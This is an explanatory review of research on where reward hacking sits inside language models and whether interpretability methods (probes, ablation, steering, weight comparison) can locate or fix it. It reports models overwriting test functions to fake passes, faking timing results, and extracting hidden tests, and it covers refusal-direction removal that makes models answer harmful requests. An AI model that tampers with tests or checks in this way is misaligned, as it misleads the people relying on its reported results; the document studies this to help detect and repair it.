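# Where reward hacking sits inside language models, and whether it can be fixed there

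## Reward hacking and the parts of a language model

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. It became a practical problem for language models when developers began training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more common. If a developer wants working code, for example, the algorithm reinforces any attempt that passes the check, even if the code doesn't work.

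Since 2025, several research groups have looked for the part of a language model that reward hacking depends on. A language model is a long chain of numerical operations with billions of adjustable numbers. If a hack depends on only a few of those numbers, developers could change them and leave the rest alone. If it depends on numbers throughout the model, they have to fix it another way, by changing the reward or the training data, or by retraining the whole model.

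### What counts as a hack

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the definition in symbols. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the model's answer. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is what the answer is worth to the people who set the task, which nobody can observe directly. The proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the score that training uses. The difference between them,

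$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y),$$

is the proxy gap, and reward hacking occurs when training moves probability towards answers that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$.

In code the gap can be very plain. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small open models on LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every unit test (a unit test runs the code on a known input and checks the result). The tests sat in a function called `run_tests()`, which the models could overwrite, though no prompt suggested it. The models learned to submit, along with some worthless solution, a replacement of roughly this kind:

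```python
def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed")
```

The original function used assertions, which halt the program when a result is wrong. A print statement cannot fail, so the answer gets 3.5 points whether or not the solution is correct.

An honest error, such as misreading the problem and submitting a faulty function, also leaves the user without working code. But the function fails the tests, so the proxy reward and the true reward are both low. Some attempts are harder to classify. A model may rewrite the tests so clumsily that its own solution still fails them, or it may rewrite them and also solve the problem. Hack rates from different experiments therefore depend on how each team classifies such attempts, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, asks researchers to state their rule. Classifying an attempt doesn't require judging what the model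 meant to do. In its writing on evaluation cheating, the US standards agency NIST uses the evaluator's intent as the criterion, not the model's.

Wu and Tang deliberately rigged their environment and do not present it as typical of production systems. Frontier models also find exploits in environments that were not rigged for them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating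 attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and METR regards neither figure as robust. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that in 2025 METR caught an earlier OpenAI model, o3, using a similar overwriting trick. The model replaced Python's timing functions so that a speed test recorded very short run times.

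Strictly, these were evaluations, so the models were chasing a score with no training attached to it. What METR saw could be a habit left over from training, or something that a capable problem-solver comes up with on the spot. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, has some evidence on this. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it, at rates that The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs in cybersecurity tasks. AISI found no clear link with raw capability and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. (NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which the more capable models generally cheated more, so the matter is open.)

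A comparison within one model family also points to training as a cause of reward hacking. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, 13 frontier models had exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. V3 itself had a rate of 0.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the contrast suggestive, which seems right for a single pair of models on a single benchmark. If reinforcement learning did cause the behaviour, it did so by changing the model's weights, and one can ask which of those changes were responsible.

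### Tokens, layers and weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens; one head might, for instance, carry the name of a function from the prompt to the point where the model is about to call it. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

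$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*. It therefore has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, any of which might contribute to a hack.

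Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever layer 5 contributes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. A researcher can therefore detect a behaviour well after the layer that produced it.

Weights also differ from activations. Weights are the numbers that make up the heads and blocks. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using those weights, including the numbers in the residual stream. Learning to hack changes the weights, which then produce a pattern of activations when the model hacks in a given answer.

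Developers often freeze a model's original weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA, a common type, adds the product $UV$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $U$ has 32 columns, the adapter has 262,144 numbers to train, about 1.6 per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$. Such a product can shift the matrix's output along at most 32 independent directions, which is what "a change of rank 32" means. A low-rank change has few such directions. Developers can switch the adapter off by leaving out $UV$.

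### How a single hack can steer the training

A reward computed by a program, such as unit tests for code or an answer checker for mathematics, can be flawed even though it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Wang and colleagues point out that such rewards are narrow because they cover only the final result, not how the model reached it.

A common algorithm for training on checkable rewards is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO drops that network, as *DAPO* (2025) explains, and compares attempts with one another. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, or complete attempts. Rollout $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

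$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. The update raises the probability of rollouts with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others, in the plain account that *COPO* (2025) gives.

Suppose that the problem is hard and the group has four rollouts. Three make an honest attempt, fail the tests and earn 0. The fourth overwrites the test function and earns 1. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) by dividing by the group size, is

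$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

So the hack has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each honest attempt has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes the hack more likely and the honest attempts less likely, along with any sound reasoning they contained.

If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero, and the group would contribute no gradient apart from the optional penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. So on a problem that is too hard for the model, one hack supplies the entire signal. That signal is stronger when success is rarer, because the formula gives a lone success in a group of $G$ an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.87 for the groups of 16 that Wu and Tang used. The scale of the reward makes no difference, since 3.5 points against 0.5 yields the same advantages as 1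 against 0. An honest solution and a hack that both pass receive equal advantages.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the tokens in a line that overwrites the tests are weighted the same as those in the import statements above it. The algorithm does not limit the update to the tokens involved in the cheating or to the parts of the model that produced them.

### Five things "located" can mean

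Researchers who say that a behaviour sits somewhere in a model may have any of these in mind:

- It depends on a few layers or components. Remove some attention heads, say (an ablation), and the hacking stops while the rest of the model's work carries on.
- It lies along one direction in the activations. In the simplest recipe, one takes the average activation over hacking texts and subtracts the average over honest ones. A probe, which is a simple classifier, can then measure how far a new text lies along that line, and steering pushes the activations one way or the other. A direction does not pick out a layer. It may be legible through half the depth of the model.
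- It came from a small change of the weights. Subtract the weights before training from the weights after it, and see whether only a few numbers differ, or whether the difference has low rank.
- It happens at one stretch of the text, perhaps where the model begins to write its own `run_tests()`, or some sentences earlier, where it settles on a plan. Copying activations at those tokens from one run into another (activation patching) is a way to find out.
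- It sits in an adapter trained for the purpose. This is location by design: the experimenter tries to steer the hack into a removable part during training, and then has to find out whether all of it went there.

A behaviour can be concentrated in one of these senses and spread out in another. The clearest example comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no hacking involved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged. The change was small by number of weights, but it was spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix except the layer-normalisation weights (part of the rescaling steps), which hardly changed. It also had nearly full rank, averaging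 more than 99 per cent of the highest rank possible in the four models the paper lists. A LoRA adapter typically does the reverse, changing almost every number in a matrix but along only a few directions.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is among their models, with 86.0 per cent of its weights matching those of the base model. On that count, whatever raised its exploit rate lies in the other 14 per cent, mixed up with everything else the model learned, and in a model of that size 14 per cent still means tens of billions of weights. (That 14 per cent of the weights changed and 13.9 per cent of the benchmark attempts were exploits is a coincidence.)

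The finding that few weights change is itself disputed, because it partly reflects the number format. Mukherjee and colleagues worked with weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 1 can move only in steps of about 0.008, so smaller changes are lost to rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity disappears after accounting for this rounding, although the updates still favour the same weights from run to run, which rounding alone would not explain. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that during a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54 per cent of full-precision weights stayed the same across an update. That figure is for single updates and the earlier ones are for whole training runs, so they do not directly contradict each other. Rounding may also have inflated the rank figures, because it generally raises the measured rank of a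 low-rank change.

### Targeted and global fixes

A targeted fix changes only an identified region: it removes a few heads, subtracts a direction, restores some weights or discards an adapter. A global fix changes the reward, the data or the model as a whole, for example by penalising hacks during training. Targeted fixes are attractive because they might preserve the model's coding ability. A hack and an honest solution to the same problem share much, from the Python syntax to the interpretation of the question, and under GRPO a penalty on the hack lowers the probability of all its tokens. Changing only the part that carries the hack would leave the model's coding ability intact, provided that such a part exists and that coding does not also depend on it.

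Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in its activations. This objection is hard to counter for loopholes that someone has already found. The case for internal fixes therefore rests on loopholes that nobody has noticed, where a falling hack rate is weak evidence of success. METR worries that future models might show fewer bad tendencies because they have learned to evade detection.

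How much a targeted fix could achieve also depends on whether different hacks share a mechanism. Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels (padding and flattery, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with tests) and propose that all are instances of one general strategy of satisfying the evaluator when that is easier than doing the task. Their hypothesis is about training rather than layers or weights, but it is consistent with a single region being responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the exploitation of learned rewards, of visible tests and of the execution environment as distinct mechanisms. If they are also distinct inside the model, removing the part responsible for rewriting tests would not stop padding or flattery.

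## Methods for testing where a behaviour sits

Researchers use about seven methods to find the part of a model that carries a hack, and the results can support three different claims. The hack may be *readable* in a region, meaning that someone could use the activations there to tell a hacking answer from an honest one. The model may *need* the region in order to hack. Or the region may be the *best place to intervene*. Any one of these claims can be true of a region without the other two being true.

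*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied needless questions, a milder fault than reward hacking. The team gave open models with 2 to 14 billion weights one-line requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now", each with a list of three items. The model had to name the right item or, if the request fitted more than one, ask a question. Each request came in two versions with the same wording but different items, so only the ambiguity varied. In four of the five model families that the team could use, the models asked a question in 84 to 90 per cent of the clear cases.

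### Reading the activations

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for hacking texts and close to 0 for honest ones. Researchers train one probe per layer, try it on new texts and plot the result against depth. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random hacking text above a random honest one. Chance is 0.5.

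A high AUC shows only that the hack can be read from that layer. The AUC tends to rise and then stay high because the residual stream carries earlier contributions forward. The layer with the best probe may therefore contribute nothing to the behaviour. The probe may also be using information that is plain from the text. In the experiment by Zavattari and colleagues, probes predicted whether the model would ask a question with an AUC of at least 0.997 in every family. On Qwen2.5-3B, though, a classifier given only the wording of the prompt and some facts about the items reached 0.93 to 0.99.

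The team trained a second set of probes to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four families these probes were correct even where the model went on to ask a needless question, so the activations contained the information that the request was clear. The team then pushed the activations further towards "clear" in two families. This removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma. Pushing towards "ambiguous" produced new questions in 0 of 13 and 1 of 12 cases, but there were too few cases to rule out a modest effect. As far as these tests could tell, the models did not use the information in deciding whether to ask. A probe that detects a flawed solution just before the model rewrites the tests could likewise be picking up information that plays no part in the hack.

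A difference-of-means direction needs no training. For matched hacking and clean texts, read at the same layer and position, it is

$$d = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{hack}} - h_{\text{clean}}).$$

The dot product $h\cdot d$ then scores any new text. If the scores clearly separate the two sets of texts, the sets differ along $d$, but we still don't know what the difference is. If the hacking answers are shorter, or all contain the words `def run_tests`, then $d$ partly encodes length or the function name. Matching the texts closely helps rule out such differences, but this is hard for hacks because a hack and an honest solution are different programs.

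### Changing the activations

Ablation can take out a direction as well as a component. With $\hat d$ for the direction scaled to length 1, steering and ablation give

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \hat d, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Steering tests whether a push along the direction is enough to change the behaviour. Ablation tests whether the model needs what is there.

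A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, and if the model writes nonsense, it also stops hacking, so it is worth checking that the effect grows with the size of the push. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) did this for refusal, where a chat model declines a request. In eight models, adding 1.5 units of the refusal direction raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, and subtracting the same amount lowered it by 0.09 to 0.28. Half the amount always had a smaller effect of the same sign.

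Ablation can make a component seem necessary for a behaviour when removing it has simply damaged the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one direction from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B ended 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Of the other directions tried, the better one removed 4 per cent of refusals while keeping the output coherent. Ablation can also miss a component's real contribution if another component takes over. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite work on "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed.

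Ablating a direction at a single layer, such as layer 10, may not be enough, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) explains that refusal researchers commonly remove the direction at every layer for this reason. If the behaviour then stops, the model needs the direction to produce it, but the test does not show which layer the direction comes from.

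Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a model carries a fact. They begin with a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which their model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise on the tokens for the Space Needle cuts the probability to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run, but put back the original activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and measure how much of the probability returns:

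$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Seattle}\mid \text{noisy prompt}, v_{t,\ell}) - p(\text{Seattle}\mid \text{noisy prompt}).$$

A large effect shows that this activation is enough to restore the answer in an otherwise damaged run, but the model may not need it in a normal run, since several places may each be enough. The resolution is also coarser than the formula suggests, because Hase and colleagues usually restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together. A peak at layer 6 therefore refers to a window around layer 6.

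To test where reward hacking sits, a researcher would copy activations from a hacking run into an honest one. The two runs need different versions of the prompt or different models, such as the model before and after training. If the prompt and model are both the same, the activations are identical up to the end of the prompt, and after that the texts diverge and their positions no longer correspond.

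Copying a whole activation transfers everything it encodes. Zavattari and colleagues instead changed only the component along the probe's direction, at the last token of the prompt. At the better of the two strengths they tested, this turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions into actions, depending on the model family. In the 36-layer Qwen model, the figure was 97 per cent at layer 28, 23 per cent at layer 24 and zero at layer 20, although the probes had become accurate well before layer 28. The most effective layer ranged from 55 to 81 per cent of the way through the network across models, so researchers could not take the location from one model and apply it to the rest.

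A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into named pieces. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and approximates each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

with nearly all the $z_j$ equal to zero. Researchers look at the texts that make a given $z_j$ large, label the feature accordingly ("harmful request", say), and then amplify it or set it to zero. A feature that responds to hacking is readable in the same sense as a good probe, and it needs the same causal test. On Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues found ten features out of about 16,000 that predicted needless questions about as well as the full probe. Fixing those ten at a value typical of direct action changed 7 of 78 cases. A different set, specific to the behaviour and with apt labels about choice and unclarity, changed none. They tried only a mild dose at one layer. Sparse autoencoders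 are also expensive to train, so most work relies on published ones. For Gemma, Joad and colleagues had them for layers 9, 20 and 31, and acknowledge that this patchy coverage may bias results towards later layers.

The remaining method compares the model's weights before and after training. It shows how much each layer changed, and a singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the change by size. It is the only one of the seven methods that measures what training changed rather than what the finished model computes. But the size of a change doesn't show how much it contributes to hacking, because the same training run also taught the model to format its answers and perhaps to write better code, and a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later ones. Finding out which changes the hacking depends on requires restoring the old weights one layer at a time and measuring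 the hack rate again. Training a second copy on the same problems without the loophole also helps, because changes that appear in both copies are unlikely to be specific to hacking.

### Two invented models

In this invented example, models A and B each have eight layers and hack in 40 per cent of attempts. A researcher has found a direction that separates hacking from honest answers in both. She removes it from the output of one layer at a time, then from all eight together, and records how many percentage points the hack rate falls.

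| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 36 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 36 |

If every layer mattered equally, each would account for 12.5 per cent of the summed effect. Layer 4 has the largest share in both models, but it accounts for 87 per cent (34/39) in model B and only 21 per cent (5/24) in model A. Intervening at layer 4 alone would cut B's hacking rate from 40 to 6 per cent, close to the 4 per cent that removal at every layer achieves, but would leave A's at 35 per cent. Yet the hack depends on a single direction in both models, and a probe might give much the same curve for each.

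In A, removing the direction everywhere has a larger effect than the eight separate removals added together (36 points against 24). This suggests that the layers compensate for one another, so that when one stops writing the direction, others write enough extra for the model to still hack. A threshold would produce the same numbers without any compensation. If the model hacks whenever the total along the direction exceeds some level, and the total is usually well above that level, removing one layer's contribution would seldom matter, even if the other layers did not change. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher can check whether later layers write more of the direction when an earlier layer stops writing it.

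Small effects like those in A also take a great many attempts to measure. With 200 attempts per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 40 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.4\times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points, so A's entire profile could be noise. Reducing the error to one point takes 4,800 attempts per condition. And whichever layer comes out on top in a noisy profile will probably look better than it is. Zavattari and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the layer on one set of cases and testing it once on another. For the model OLMo-3 that gave 72 per cent, where choosing on the test cases would have given 80.

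### Controls

The most common control is to repeat an intervention with random directions. For a fair comparison, the random push should be as strong as the real one. *Which Words a Model Fears* matched their strength in two ways. The researchers first used random directions of the same length as the real one, which moved refusal by at most 0.02. They then lengthened the random pushes by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until these disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. The real direction still had the larger effect in every model.

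The random control in the over-asking experiment was weaker. The method moved each activation from one group's average to the other's, and along a random direction those averages nearly coincide, so the control barely changed the activations. The team acknowledges this, and also that it ran the control only at the lower of its two doses. At that dose, the real direction changed 12 to 20 per cent of cases in four model families and 75 per cent in the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4. The random directions changed none, and the fair comparison is with these figures rather than the 72 to 100 per cent from the higher dose.

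Even a well-matched random direction is a weak control, because it corresponds to nothing the model has learned. A stricter test uses a meaningful direction that ought to be irrelevant, such as one separating texts about vampires from texts about werewolves. Zavattari and colleagues used a direction more closely related to the behaviour, the difference between prompts that told the model always to ask and prompts that told it never to ask. On Qwen, at the same dose, this style direction changed 5 of 74 cases, while the direction they had found changed 15. On Gemma, the style direction changed all 76 cases, while the direction they had found changed 9. The direction they found on Gemma was therefore not the most effective one for changing the behaviour, whatever it encodes.

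Probes need their own controls. If a researcher shuffles the labels and retrains the probe, the AUC should drop to about 0.5. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the training texts to the test texts, perhaps because both contain answers to the same prompt. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the model's output shows whether the activations add anything. For example, Wu and Tang's models learned to hack by replacing `run_tests()`, which can be found by searching the answer for that name. A probe is worth using if it detects the hack before the model has written it, or catches hacks that the search misses.

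Training varies from run to run, so a claim about a trained model, or about a fix that involves training, needs results from several random seeds. An intervention can lower the hack rate by making the model worse at everything, so coding experiments should also count correct solutions before and after it, using hidden tests that the model cannot touch. A drop in hacking with no rise in honest solutions may still be welcome, but it is not a repair.

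### The refusal direction

The best-known claim that one direction controls a behaviour concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found a direction in each by subtracting the mean activation over harmless instructions from the mean over harmful ones. Removing this direction (ablation) made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it (steering) made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment is the obvious template for anyone looking for a hacking direction.

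Wollschläger and colleagues later found many refusal directions, rather than a single one, by replacing the averaging with an automated search. They searched for directions that raise refusal when added, end it when removed and leave harmless answers unchanged. In some models, whole cones of directions worked, meaning every combination $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ of a few basis directions $b_i$ with no negative $\lambda_i$. They also point out that two perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because removing one can alter what later layers write along the other. Several refusal directions remained even under a stricter test of independence. However, such a search may find directions that can control refusal but that the model itself seldom uses.

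Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction in a model's activations. A prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions in each of three models, for requests ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. Steering along nearly any of them made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. One exception was the "incomplete" direction in Qwen, which left refusals near the 50 per cent built into the test set. Which direction was used mainly affected the style of the refusal.

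Ablation gave a different result. On a shared pool of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing any one of the 11 directions ended between 0 and 14.1 per cent of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together ended 81.1 per cent. If the team had only used steering, it would have had good reason to conclude that there was one mechanism. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested a shared core of features plus many specialised ones. Similarly, in reward hacking, a direction that turns both test-rewriting and flattery up and down would not show that the two have the same source.

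The answer can also depend on the layer and the model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into two groups of features, one tied to dangerous content and the other to deflections in which the model talks about itself. At layer 20, removing either group affected mainly its own kind of refusal. At layer 31, removing the dangerous-content group also affected the other kind. In GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction ended refusal while keeping the output coherent. Arditi's result still shows that one direction can control refusal in many models, but not that refusal has a single source in those models or that every model has such a direction.

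### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They then replaced each fact with a false one by editing various layers with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix. If tracing were a good guide to editing, the edits should have worked best at the layers where it located the fact.

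Edits did not work better at layers where tracing found a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. This may be partly because ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little when other editing methods and goals were tested, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across those, the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

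Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has stored. Tracing shows where the information travels in a normal run, which does not establish where an edit would take effect.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the location was right. They started from a method that picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose probes best detect truthful answers, and pushes those heads towards truthfulness. With the method's original push, a difference of means, editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, nearly matching fine-tuning of the whole model. They also edited 24 single heads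 picked at random, and five worked as well as anything else they tried, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

A favoured location can therefore outperform a random one under a crude edit but not under an optimised one, so the random location has to receive the same optimisation as the favoured one. This result weakens localisation claims most when the edit adds something new, because a flexible enough method can do that almost anywhere. Ablation is less affected because it can only remove what is already there.

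Later evidence on facts is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in a text in several passes instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research deals with facts because they have a clear subject and right answer, so its patterns may not hold for other things a model learns. Reward hacking is closer to a policy than to a fact, since the model has to do it in some situations and refrain in others.

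The over-asking experiment involved a policy. Zavattari and colleagues found the layers where their direction took effect, then trained two adapters per model on the same corrected examples. One adapter could change only those layers, and the other could change every layer. An adapter passed if it at least halved the simulated supervisor's interventions and workload, kept nearly all the legitimate questions and left general ability roughly unchanged.

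On Qwen the restricted adapter passed with all three datasets, using 3.3 million trainable weights against 15 million, while the unrestricted one suppressed too many legitimate questions every time. In three other families the unrestricted adapter was the better choice. The restricted one collapsed on Gemma and Mistral-Nemo and wore away legitimate questions on OLMo-3. On Phi-4 it passed or failed depending on the seed. The team had written down two rules for predicting which models would suit a restricted edit, one based on overlap with the style direction and the other on the depth of the effective layers. Both failed on new families. (The predictions were private notes, so readers have only the authors' word for the timing.)

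Knowing the location was more useful for steering the model while it ran. On Qwen, the team steered only when the probes indicated that the request was clear but the model was about to ask a question anyway. Failures per 200 episodes fell from 91, 86 and 95 in three runs to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model in its prompt to avoid unnecessary questions increased failures in all three runs.

The researchers originally set out to study another fault, in which models repeated a question that the user had already answered. Three models did this at rates of 45 to 67 per cent. The fault disappeared when the program running the model included the earlier question in the prompt, with no change to any weight or activation.

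## The claim that hacking concentrates in layers 3 to 7

*The Horcrux* (2025), by Subramanyam Sahoo and Jared Junkin, makes the most direct claim that reward hacking has a location. They write that hacking concentrates in specific regions of the network and that layers 3 to 7 are the most sensitive to intervention. If that held for language models in general, developers could work on those five layers and leave the rest alone, but the paper contains very little evidence for the claim about layers. It was a poster at a robotics safety workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and Sahoo and Junkin call it a position paper in their submission checklist.

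### The system and its training data

Sahoo and Junkin did not examine an existing language model. They built a system called MITD (mechanistically interpretable task decomposition), which breaks a task into subtasks and uses separate transformers to plan, coordinate and execute them. The appendix gives their sizes:

| Module | Copies | Layers in each | Heads per layer | Width of residual stream |
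|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 8 | 12 | 768 |
| Executor | 4 | 6 | 8 | 512 |

The planner has the same dimensions as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the system uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so the six modules have roughly 217 million weights in total, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors.

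The training data were 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which human raters chose the better of two replies. Another 50 samples were held out for evaluation. Texts were capped at 512 tokens, so the three training passes covered at most about 3 million tokens, counting both replies. This is far too little to teach a model of this size fluent English from scratch, let alone a strategy for exploiting a reward. The modules may have started from GPT-2's weights, but the published settings don't list this, and MITD is described in the checklist as "a new pretraining architecture".

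The data are also an odd choice for the subject. The abstract is about embodied agents, such as robots, that exploit flaws in their reward signals, but HH-RLHF contains only chat, with no environment or tests to tamper with. A model trained on it could still learn to score well on a flawed measure of quality, for instance by padding its replies or flattering the user. Even a sound result about layers would therefore apply to that kind of hack, and might not extend to a model that rewrites its own unit tests.

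### The 34 per cent reduction

Sahoo and Junkin report as their main result that breaking tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced the frequency of reward hacking by 34 per cent across four failure modes. They credit the reduction to the number of steps and did not obtain it by changing layers 3 to 7, so it has no bearing on where the hacking sits. Changing the number of steps is a global fix because it alters how the whole system works, and it could succeed whether the hack depended on one layer or on all of them.

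Their explanation doesn't involve layers either. They suggest that a task needs enough steps to constrain simple exploits, but that the objective must stay coherent enough for the system to learn from it. That would account for a best range somewhere in the middle. (The settings list four "decomposition granularities", 2, 4, 8 and 16. If those are numbers of steps, only one of the four lies in the favoured range.)

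The reduction itself may be noise. The checklist asks for error bars or significance tests, and the authors answered "There is no need." Suppose that the figure comes from the 50 held-out samples and that half of the answers were hacks to begin with. A 34 per cent reduction would bring the rate down from 50 to 33 per cent. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

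$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}+\frac{0.33\times 0.67}{50}} \approx 0.097,$$

so a fall of 17 points is about 1.75 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. With a starting rate of 20 per cent, the same proportional reduction would be less than one standard error. Comparing answers to the same prompts could make the test more precise, but the authors would have to report that comparison.

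### The evidence about layers

The claim about layers 3 to 7 rests on a single figure. The appendix consists of settings, a short discussion and some attention maps. It doesn't define the intervention, which could have been an ablation, a steering vector or random noise, and a large response would mean something different in each case. It also doesn't give effect sizes for the layers or results from repeated training runs.

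It is also unclear which module's layers the claim refers to. An executor has only six layers, so it has no layer 7. Layers 3 to 7 make up five of the planner's twelve layers and five of the coordinator's eight. In the coordinator that is more than half the network, so the effect could hardly be called concentrated there.

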